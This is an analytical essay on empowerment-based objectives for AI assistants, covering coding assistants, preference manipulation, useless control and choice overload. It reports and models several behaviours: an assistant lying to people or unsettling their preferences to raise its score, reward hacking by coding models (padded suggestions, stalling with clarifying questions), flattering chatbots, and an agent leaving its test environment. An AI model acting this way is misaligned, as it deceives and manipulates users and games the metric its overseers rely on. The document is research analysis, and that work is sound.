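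Security flaws are a more serious case. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give the example of a model writing code that stores passwords by hashing them (scrambling them irreversibly) without a salt, the random data that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. The code runs and passes its tests, and the safer version is rarely among the model's likely continuations. They tested code from 12 models on 899 tasks. For the openly available models, between 24% and 60% of working programs failed a security test. For two of the strongest commercial models, tested on a smaller set of tasks, the rates were 6% and 8%.

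They then ranked the statements in each insecure program by how uncertain the model had been when writing them, with the most uncertain first. The vulnerable statement came first in 5% of programs, compared with 9% expected from a random order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Empower's user study, the figures were 3% and 7%. An assistant that stops where the model is uncertain would therefore be unlikely to stop at these flaws. The problem is not limited to security. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that a model can assign high probability to even the least certain tokens in an incorrect program.

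If a user would have typed the same insecure line, the assistant has only saved them some typing. But other users would have chosen something safer or noticed the problem while typing, and they lose that chance. The model may be able to find the flaw itself. Rahman and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reread programs it had written, and compared its token probabilities under a security review with those under a style review. The comparison ranked the vulnerable statement first in 60% of cases. Empower, however, uses only the probability of writing the text. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much either. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) found that three models were often overconfident about the code they had written.

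Unpredictable text can also be unimportant. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code with errors in it. Highlighting the least probable tokens was no more useful than highlighting nothing, partly because such tokens are often names that could have been different. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to change helped people work faster and make more targeted edits. These highlights required data on what people had changed in the same code, which a designer would rarely have for new code.

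Even when Empower stops in the right place, it doesn't tell the user that there is a decision to make. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes an assistant that asks the user about design decisions. One participant said they would have missed at least five design decisions without its questions. People using Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant, relied mainly on their own knowledge to notice decisions.

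### Typical programmers and this programmer

Effective empowerment depends on how a particular person behaves, but Empower's probabilities come from a general language model. During training, that model's only information about the author is the program so far. Suppose it gives `return 0` a probability of 90%, but a certain user nearly always raises an error instead. The assistant will then write `return 0` rather than leave a decision the user regularly makes to them. If a user's habits are consistent but unusual, the assistant will also stop at places where the user has nothing to decide.

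This problem could hardly have shown up in the simulations. The method is meant to learn from human-written text, but the language model that simulated the programmer had also written the training programs, so the assistant had learned from the programmer it was helping. It had not learned from the real participants' code, which may be one reason they accepted so few suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on competitive programming problems. They note that everyday code differs in style and difficulty, so the method may need a better way of estimating what users would type, and they leave more general coding tasks to future work. No replication or published critique of the method seems to have appeared since.

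### A fixed rule is not an optimized score

Empower picks all its training examples before training starts. The assistant then learns to imitate them and is not rewarded for finding new ways to raise the user's empowerment. The lunar-lander copilot instead learned by trial and error, so it could discover hovering.

Coding tools trained with rewards have learned similar shortcuts. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of its Copilot model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced overlong suggestions padded with comments. GitHub also warns that focusing on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor found that its coding model Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. A user could mistake this behaviour for leaving important decisions to them.

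An assistant rewarded for the unpredictability of the user's next edit could find shortcuts, such as leaving a bug with several plausible fixes or stopping before every variable name. It might even gain from making the user's behaviour less predictable. Empower's assistant did none of these things, but its training gave it no way to discover such tricks, so its good behaviour is very little evidence about what a system strongly optimized for an empowerment score would do.

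## An assistant that changes its user to raise the score

Suppose a canteen serves two dishes. One regular takes the soup (option A) on 90% of days and the curry (option B) on the other 10%, and always gets the dish they ask for. Since each choice leads to its own outcome for certain, their effective empowerment equals the uncertainty about what they will choose:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

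Suppose an assistant makes this person doubt their taste for soup until they choose each dish half the time. Their effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, although the canteen serves the same two dishes and the person can do nothing new.

Unsettling the preference can score higher than adding a real option. If the assistant gets the canteen to add a salad, and the person eats it instead of soup one day in ten, the score is 0.92 bits.

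The gain also builds up over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the total score is 4.7 bits for the undisturbed person and 10 bits for the undecided one. Even if the assistant took seven days to change the person's mind and the score was zero during that time, the total would be slightly higher than if it had left the person alone.

Channel capacity is 1 bit both before and after, because it is calculated for whichever way of choosing gives the highest value. An assistant that maximizes capacity therefore gains nothing by making the person's choice less predictable, but it can still gain by steering them toward the option that leads to more options later. If A leads to a place with no further options and B to a place with four, the person's expected capacity at the next step is 0.2 bits with their present habits, and 2 bits if the assistant persuades them to always choose B.

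These incentives matter only if the assistant can change people's habits and can learn that doing so raises its score. The simulated cook in Myers and colleagues' Overcooked tests was an imitation program, so those tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of a related problem, in which an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations might exploit its reward.

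### Reliable people and useful lies

Goal-attainment power is also 1 bit throughout the canteen example, because it doesn't depend on how often the person wants each dish. But it rises when they choose more reliably. Someone who picks the wrong dish 20% of the time scores log₂(2 × 0.8²), or about 0.36 bits. If they do so 5% of the time, they score about 0.85 bits.

Clearer labels or a good night's sleep could produce that improvement. An earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), notes that if a person's β depends on their situation, the assistant has an incentive to choose situations where β is higher. This is usually welcome, but the formula gives equal credit to any method that raises β, including drilling someone in a routine until they stop having second thoughts.

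A person's power also depends on what other people do, so it often rises when people can predict one another. Drivers get where they are going more reliably if they all expect one another to keep to the same side of the road. That expectation is true, but a false one can also raise the score.

For example, two neighbours have a broken footbridge that takes two people to repair. Every Saturday, each is equally likely to want to repair the bridge or work in their own garden. Gardening always succeeds. Neither will walk to the bridge unless they think the other is at least 70% likely to come. If both know the facts, neither goes, because even a neighbour who always followed their wishes would come only half the time. Each can therefore reach only one goal, gardening, and scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

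Then an assistant tells each neighbour that the other is 70% likely to come. Both now go whenever they want the bridge repaired, so each has a 50% chance of reaching that goal. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, each scores log₂(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits. The lie has raised both scores. It has also sent the neighbours on walks that weren't worth taking by their own standard, and half the time they wait at the bridge alone, but the formula doesn't count this wasted time.

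Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of behaviour in their 2026 paper, where they expect, without a formal proof, that their system might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. This could happen in coordination problems, or in dilemmas where people who respond sensibly to one another still end up with a bad result. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increases people's total power by its own measure. That defence is weak if the measure leaves out drawbacks that the people themselves care about, as it does at the bridge.

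The 2025 version modelled each person as having fixed beliefs about what others would do, so the assistant had less to gain from changing people. The later version can include how people adapt to the assistant's past behaviour, which is more realistic but also lets the assistant plan how to influence them.

As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's human model predicts. This would discourage lying and encourage the assistant to share its predictions. Whether it prevents the lie depends on its weight. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, believing 70% when the true figure is 50% is an error of about 0.13 bits, while the lie raises each neighbour's score by 0.32 bits. If the penalty is subtracted directly from each person's score, the lie still raises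 the score unless the designer multiplies the penalty by more than about 2.6.

The penalty also compares people's beliefs with the assistant's model rather than with the truth. If the model is wrong about the neighbours, the assistant loses reward when people don't share its mistake. And the penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it wouldn't help the canteen regular who no longer likes soup.

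### When the person being changed is also the judge

Other objectives have the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences people use to judge them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea, so he rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

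Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to try to solve this by choosing which version of Bob does the rating, and they find a flaw in every one.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because the converted Bob approves |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
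| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, under a ban on influencing preferences | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait wins attention today and loses trust later |
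| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is the right one |
| Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often the system can only do nothing, as in Bob's case |

Effective empowerment resembles the first row because it scores people by how they behave at each moment, including after the assistant has changed them. For that row, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that looks far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the person if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. Their proof covers a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second. The canteen meets this condition if effective empowerment is the reward and the assistant can't add dishes, since the average is 1 bit after the change and 0.47 bits without it.

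### Teaching, persuading and manipulating

Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing the user may be the whole purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They also observe that changing the story, but not the mathematics, can make the influence on Bob look desirable. If the system shows him exercise classes that he dreads at first and later enjoys, it could earn the same points while acting as a good coach. It may therefore be impossible to judge from the numbers alone whether an influence is acceptable.

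Roughly, teaching gives someone accurate information or a skill, and persuading gives them reasons for a choice. Manipulation changes their choice in a way they would object to if they understood it, such as by lying or exploiting a weakness. The boundaries are unclear (a careful selection of true facts can mislead), and philosophers still disagree about which changes to a person's values are legitimate. Even the clear cases are a problem for an empowerment score, as three messages to the canteen regular show.

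| What the assistant tells them | How often they choose soup | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: the curry no longer contains the nuts they dislike | 90%, then 50% | 0.47, then 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A lie: several people fell ill after eating the soup | 90%, then 50% | 0.47, then 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The truth: the curry has far more salt than they thought | 50%, then 90% | 1, then 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

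Effective empowerment rewards the lie as much as the first truth, and it penalizes the second truth because that truth helps the person decide. Capacity is the same in all three cases, so it gives the assistant no reason to lie about the soup or to correct a mistake about the curry.

Some lies lower a person's goal-attainment power. If avoiding nuts is one of the possible goals, a person with false information about which dish contains nuts will sometimes fail to avoid them. But changing a person's goals doesn't lower their score. If the assistant talks someone out of caring about nuts, the score stays the same, because a goal-agnostic assistant has no record of what they cared about.

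*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs while it tries to improve their wellbeing. The limits would come from the person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their own wants should be shaped. Adding such limits to an empowerment objective seems sensible, but the assistant would then have to learn something about what the person wants, even if only how they want to be influenced.

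### What people approve of and what they later regret

Nobody trained the assistants in the two studies below to maximize empowerment, so the results don't show how an empowerment maximizer would behave. But developers commonly train chatbots partly on human ratings, and the results show how responses that users approve of can fail to support their autonomy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma led the study while working at Anthropic. The study defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. This definition concerns what happens to a person, not what they remain able to do. Someone who sends an AI-written public comment that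 misstates their view is disempowered in this sense, even though they could have written their own.

That differs from every measure of empowerment discussed so far. A user who sends whatever the chatbot drafts has low effective empowerment because their next action is predictable, but their channel capacity is unchanged. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy and starts ending relationships may have more influence on the world than before.

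A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential in each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on such a short scale. Anthropic gives the following rates of severe potential.

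| Type of potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgment to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. People appeared to have adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

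Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study can't separate these causes from changes in the models.

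Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so ratings are least useful as a warning when the deception has worked.

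Anthropic describes users who asked the chatbot what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and who usually accepted the answer. The chatbot most often distorted users' beliefs through flattering agreement with something they already suspected. Unlike the assistant in the canteen, it mostly did not push people in a direction of its own.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the training signal would correct this. They used a preference model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and is used to train chatbots. The model chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for predicted approval, but it made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

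*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that may support a user's agency, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. One behaviour is avoiding value manipulation. A user states an odd value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and faces a choice between that value and an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant loses points for steering the user towards the money. The average score was 42.1%, and Anthropic's models did worst, at 25.1%. Yet Anthropic's models scored highest overall and at leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%, against 17.8% for xAI's models).

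Going along with someone's values and declining to decide for them are therefore separate skills, and a single agency score would hide the difference. The value test covers only one reply to an invented user, so it can detect steering but not a lasting change in what a real person cares about. An assistant could also do well on it by agreeing with whatever the user values, though this habit would lower its scores on the tests that call for disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as optimization targets.

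## Echoes, mirrors and lamps: control that counts but does not matter

An assistant can also raise a person's empowerment score without changing the person, by giving them control they have no use for. The simplest cases arise under the original definition of empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence what it later senses. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which argues for AI that empowers people, describes two ways to inflate this measure. In a world of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types gives the agent almost complete control over what it reads. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror has much the same effect.

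Suppose a computer displays any ten lowercase letters that a person types. The person's actions then determine which of 26¹⁰ strings appears on the screen, which gives them 10 × log₂ 26, or about 47, bits of empowerment. A button that calls an ambulance gives them 1 bit. If a robot's camera can't see its own arms, which have 16 possible positions, a mirror that lets the robot tell those positions apart adds 4 bits, although the robot can't do anything it couldn't do before.

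The usual fix, which Cannell also recommends, is to measure the effect of actions on the state of the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent's control over its observations can't exceed its control over the world's state, as long as its actions reach its sensors only through that state. Control over observations can therefore grow because the agent can do more or because it can see more, and measuring states excludes the second. The mirror then adds nothing to measured control, because the position of the arms was already part of the state.

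The echo is harder to get rid of. Text on a screen is part of the world too, so displaying the letters still adds 47 bits if they would otherwise vanish. A designer can leave the screen out of the state description, but only by deciding that what it shows doesn't matter.

Channel capacity also counts control that nobody could find a way to use. Cannell points out that some string of characters you could type right now would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By this measure, you can already reach that money. For the same reason, an assistant that maximizes capacity gains nothing by reminding someone of a forgotten password.

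### A lamp or a door

Suppose a person is trapped in a room with a fixed white light, where nothing they do makes a lasting difference. An assistant can install either a lamp with 256 selectable colours or a door that lets them leave. The lamp adds log₂ 256 = 8 bits of capacity, while the door adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit because the person can stay or go. An assistant that maximizes capacity therefore installs the lamp.

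With a longer planning horizon, the door may score higher than the lamp. If the person could reach 300 different places outside, the door would score log₂ 301, or about 8.2 bits, compared with 8 bits for the 256-colour lamp. But many ordinary smart bulbs offer 16 million colours, or about 24 bits, and the outside world would have to offer more than 16 million distinguishable results to beat that. If the score covers the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one, the 256-colour lamp adds another 8 bits at every step.

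A lamp that nobody touches adds nothing to effective empowerment. However, a bored person who picks its colours at random gets the full 8 bits from it, while someone who is certain to leave through the door gets 0 bits from that choice. The door can still increase effective empowerment if the person's later actions outside have more influence and the assistant looks far enough ahead to count them.

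Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the preference for useless control can be arbitrarily strong. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot chooses what will respond to them. The robot can block every route to a goal and let the person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing else. The person then has eight choices at each step (flip one of the switches or wait), giving 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. That allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps or never go. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore leaves the person unable to reach any goal, and adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

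Measures of information also don't depend on which button does what. In another of their examples, an interface has two buttons, one for each of two goals. It delivers the requested goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone swaps what the buttons do, the channel capacity stays at 0.9 bits. Goal-attainment power would detect the swap, because for a person who keeps pressing the old buttons, the chance of reaching each goal falls from 90% to zero.

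### Which goals go on the list

An AI that maximizes goal-attainment power won't necessarily choose the door, though. Suppose the possible goals are being inside, being outside and having the light in each of the 256 colours, including white. Without the lamp or the door, the person can reach two of these goals (being inside and having a white light). The lamp raises that number to 257, and the door raises it to three.

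The designer could make the colours count for less by multiplying each colour's term in the sum by a weight w and keeping the other two goals at a weight of 1. The sum is then 1 + 256w with the lamp and 2 + w with the door. The door has the larger sum only if w is below 1/255, so to favour the door the designer has to judge that being outside matters more than 255 times as much as any one colour. The table ignores discounting and assumes that the person always succeeds.

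| Measure | Neither | Lamp | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 0 bits | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-attainment power, all goals equal | 1 bit | 8.01 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, each colour weighted 1/1,000 | 0.00 bits | 0.33 bits | 1.00 bit |

Heitzig and Potham exclude such weights from their basic measure. Their neutrality axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable the goals are. They also suggest a version that weights goals by how likely the person is to have them, but that version again requires estimating what the person wants.

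A designer can also leave the colours off the list, which gives them a weight of zero. The 2025 version of the proposal already warned against treating each individual state as a goal, partly because the resulting measure behaves badly when the world model becomes more detailed. If the model starts to distinguish 16 shades of each colour, the lamp gains 4 bits although nobody has touched it. Heitzig and Potham prefer broader goals, and hope to derive them from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They also warn that designers might end up with "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals. Drawing up the list requires a judgement about what people might reasonably care about, even if the assistant never guesses what this particular person wants.

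### Economists on counting options

Economists had met this problem before. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare two sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- **No choice:** all sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **More choice:** a choice between two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
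- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

Together, these force us to rank sets by counting their options. For example, a choice between red and blue light must offer as much freedom as a choice between staying in a room and leaving it. {red} offers as much freedom as {stay}, so adding blue to both means {red, blue} offers as much as {stay, blue}. {blue} offers as much as {leave}, so adding staying to both means {stay, blue} offers as much as {stay, leave}. With a third colour, the choice of light offers more freedom than the choice of whether to leave.

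Pattanaik and Xu themselves found this too crude and blamed the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. The offer of a red car adds little for a traveller who can already take a blue one, but much more for someone who only has a train.

Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), arguing that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without asking how much the options are worth. Three options that a person considers terrible give them less freedom than three they consider excellent. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only options that a reasonable person might choose as the best in the set. Even that rule doesn't clearly favour the door, because a reasonable person could have any of the 256 colours as a favourite.

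Heitzig and Potham's measure is inspired by Sen's work on people's capabilities, but its axioms closely resemble the ones he criticized. The neutrality axiom treats all goals alike, another axiom makes power increase whenever any goal becomes easier to reach, and there is also an independence axiom. For goals that a person is certain to reach, the measure is again a count, expressed as a logarithm. Heitzig and Potham avoided a list of valuable capabilities because they consider one difficult to compile, but Sen's objection still applies to the count.

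### Control that isn't there

Errors of measurement can make an assistant pursue control that doesn't exist at all. One example is the variance estimate in Du and colleagues' lander copilot, which can't tell the pilot's influence from the wind's. Suppose that in calm air the pilot's commands contribute a variance of 4 and the wind contributes 1, while in gusty air the commands contribute 1 and the wind 9. The estimate is 5 in calm air and 10 in gusty air, so the copilot prefers the gusts. For bell-shaped noise, the channel capacity is

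½ log₂(1 + variance from the pilot / variance from the wind)

which is 1.16 bits in calm air and only 0.08 bits in the gusts. Du and colleagues also assume that noise is small compared with the effect of the commands, which isn't true in the gusts.

An assistant that can restrict its own observations might also score higher by seeing less, a risk that Myers and colleagues raise. Effective empowerment counts only what the person's action adds to what the assistant can already predict. Suppose a driver always stops at red lights, always continues at green ones, and meets both equally often. An assistant that sees the light can predict what the driver will do, so the score is 0 bits. If it turns its camera away from the light but still records whether the car stops, stopping and continuing look equally likely in advance, and the driver's action determines which one happens. The score rises to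 1 bit, although the driver has gained nothing.

### Where the score tracks ability

There is still some reason to expect empowerment and success to go together. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment added up over time, J is the person's average reward across many possible sets of wants, β is their reliability as a Boltzmann-rational chooser and e is about 2.72. A high E therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so each lamp colour is as likely to matter as the way out. This is close to the assumption that Sen rejected.

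In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested the connection on agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. They measured the agents' own effective empowerment, not that of people the agents were helping. Their method, EELMA, adapts Myers and colleagues' contrastive estimate to written transcripts, so that two descriptions of the same situation don't count as different states. The calculation uses neither the agent's goal nor its success.

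The researchers first tested EELMA on a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, because they could calculate the true values for both. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values (1 would mean the same order). When the researchers reworded the descriptions of the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for a method that counted every new wording as a new state. Agents with higher EELMA scores also tended to do better at the puzzles. When agents were not told to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

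The next test used four language models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real kinds of website. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three kinds of site. On the fourth, a shop, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, but simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was had even lower correlations with reward, from −0.04 to 0.16.

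In simulated customer service for an airline, the empowerment scores of three models rose with their size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did their rewards. In a similar test for a shop, the smaller the model, the higher its score. The models completed only 3% to 7% of those tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands. Each command produced its own error message, so the models' actions had a large effect on what they saw next. The echo appeared here even though nobody was trying to game the measurement. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test environment in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks.

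High scores can still indicate control that matters. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The estimate can fall below zero, although true mutual information can't. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important.

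Song and colleagues also acknowledge that more options don't always make an agent more capable, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They didn't train any of the agents to raise its score, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the score would still track ability if they had. They warn that optimizing for empowerment could encourage agents to game the measure, and they recommend measuring success at tasks alongside it.

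## How many options to offer: long menus and wrong models of human ability

An assistant can also offer too many options even when each is worth having. Suppose it offers a menu of k items, each of which always leads to a different result that the person might want. The channel capacity is log₂ k, or 2.58 bits for 6 items, 4.25 bits for 19 and about 10 bits for 1,000. Adding an item always raises the capacity, however hard it becomes for a real person to choose. Effective empowerment is the same as channel capacity here for someone who wants each item equally often, even if they keep picking the wrong one.

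Goal-attainment power can fall as the menu grows, because it depends on how reliably the person gets what they want. Heitzig and Potham work out where it peaks for a Boltzmann-rational person. Leaving out the discount for delay, the derivation has four steps:

1. As at the four doors, the person picks the item they want with probability p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).
2. Any of the k items could be the one they want, and p is the same for each, so their power is I = log₂(k × p^ζ).
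3. One more item adds a goal but makes every goal harder to reach. The gain is proportional to 1/k and the loss to ζ / (e^β + k − 1).
4. The two balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 items for a person with a β of 2, 19 for a β of 3 and 54 for a β of 4. The assistant maximizes softly, so it is most likely to choose these lengths but can choose others.

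Even at the best length, the person often gets the wrong item. On a long menu p is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, so with ζ = 2 they get what they want only slightly more than half the time. A designer who wanted them to succeed about 90% of the time would need a ζ of about 10, which would shrink the menu for someone with a β of 3 from 19 items to two.

The formula also doesn't determine which items to keep. Suppose a kitchen can make 100 dishes and a diner with a β of 3 is equally likely to want any of them. If the assistant picks 19 dishes without knowing the diner's wishes, the menu includes the dish they want 19% of the time. When it does, they choose it 53% of the time, so they get it on 10% of visits. With all 100 dishes available, they get it on 17%. The short menu scores higher (2.4 bits against 1.5) because ζ gives extra weight to reliably getting the dishes that remain, but the diner does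 better with the long one. A short menu of popular dishes might beat both, but the assistant would have to know something about what people want.

### When the assistant is wrong about β

The best menu length depends heavily on β, and the assistant may have the wrong value for it. The table shows goal-attainment power for three people and three menus, with ζ = 2. The percentages are how often each person picks the item they want.

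| Menu | Channel capacity | Person with β = 1 | Person with β = 2 | Person with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 1 bit | 0.10 bits (73%) | 0.63 bits (88%) | 0.86 bits (95%) |
| 6 items | 2.58 bits | −0.43 bits (35%) | 1.09 bits (60%) | 1.94 bits (80%) |
| 19 items | 4.25 bits | −1.61 bits (13%) | 0.69 bits (29%) | 2.40 bits (53%) |

An assistant that assumes a person's β is 3 offers 19 items and expects the person to have 2.4 bits of power. If β is really 2, the person gets about 0.7 bits, but a six-item menu would have given them about 1.1. The opposite mistake loses about as much power, since a person whose β is 3 gets 1.9 bits from the six-item menu instead of 2.4. The score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of loss, though the first person is struggling with a long list and the second isn't offered something they could easily have chosen.

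Overestimating human ability also raises the scores the assistant predicts. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. In the menu example, believing that β is 3 rather than 2 more than doubles the power the assistant expects to provide, even though the person hasn't changed. If the training process favoured models that predicted high scores, it would push the estimate of β upwards.

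The 2025 version of the proposal included a small experiment that couldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated person behaved as the robot's human model predicted. In a simulated grid, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way in all five training runs. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and say the idea needs independent attempts to find its faults.

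### What studies of choice overload found

Psychologists have long studied choice overload, the idea that too many options can make people worse off. In its best-known demonstration, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a grocery store tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but 30% of those who saw the small display later bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from 6 (5.5 versus 6.3 on a 7-point scale).

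Later attempts often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe unsuccessful attempts to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory. They also combined the results of 50 experiments, which had 5,036 participants in total. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options made things worse. They found signs that journals had slightly favoured studies that reported overload.

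The individual experiments varied a lot, and large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In one comparison of 4 and 16 chocolates, the larger set had a harmful effect of 0.72 for people who had not formed an idea of their ideal chocolate, and a beneficial effect of 0.36 for those who had. Offering more pencils caused a large overload effect (0.81) when the pencils differed in six ways, but none when they differed in one.

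Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found a significant overall effect once they accounted for such differences. Their meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (also titled *Choice overload*), covered 99 results from 7,202 people. They identified four influences on the effect: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what people are trying to do (buying rather than browsing, for instance). According to both meta-analyses, there is no fixed number of options at which a menu becomes too long.

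Recent results are similarly mixed:

- **Charities:** Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave more than 2,248 people real money to donate or keep. A longer list of charities slightly raised donations and made donors more satisfied, although they found the choice harder and tended to feel more regret. People avoided the decision more often only when the list was long and they could pick just one charity.
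- **Mental health exercises:** In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), people who could choose from 4 or 16 exercises seemed more likely to practise one, and were more satisfied with their decision, than people who got only one.
- **Careers:** Cai and Mo (2026), in *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, surveyed 1,036 young adults in China. Those who saw about 6.5 occupations open to them had the least difficulty deciding. The evidence that more options made it harder was weaker than the evidence that fewer did, and a survey can't show which caused which.
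- **AI recommendations:** The researchers behind *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cut their lists from six items to four because people in a pilot study felt overwhelmed.

These studies support Heitzig and Potham's general point that more options aren't always better, but they don't test the formula. They mostly measured how satisfied people were, how hard they found the choice, or whether they chose anything at all. The formula concerns people who pick the wrong item, and has no term for regret or for a shopper who chooses nothing.

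The Boltzmann model also assumes that each unwanted item is equally distracting, which seems wrong for someone who knows what they want and has an alphabetical list. But the model may overestimate the usefulness of long menus if people become less careful as they read. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) cites evidence that choices become more random when there are more options. The formula already predicts some increase in errors even if β stays the same. But if β fell from 3 with 6 items to 2 with 19, lengthening the menu would reduce the person's power from 1.9 bits to 0.7, while an assistant that assumed β was still 3 would expect a gain.

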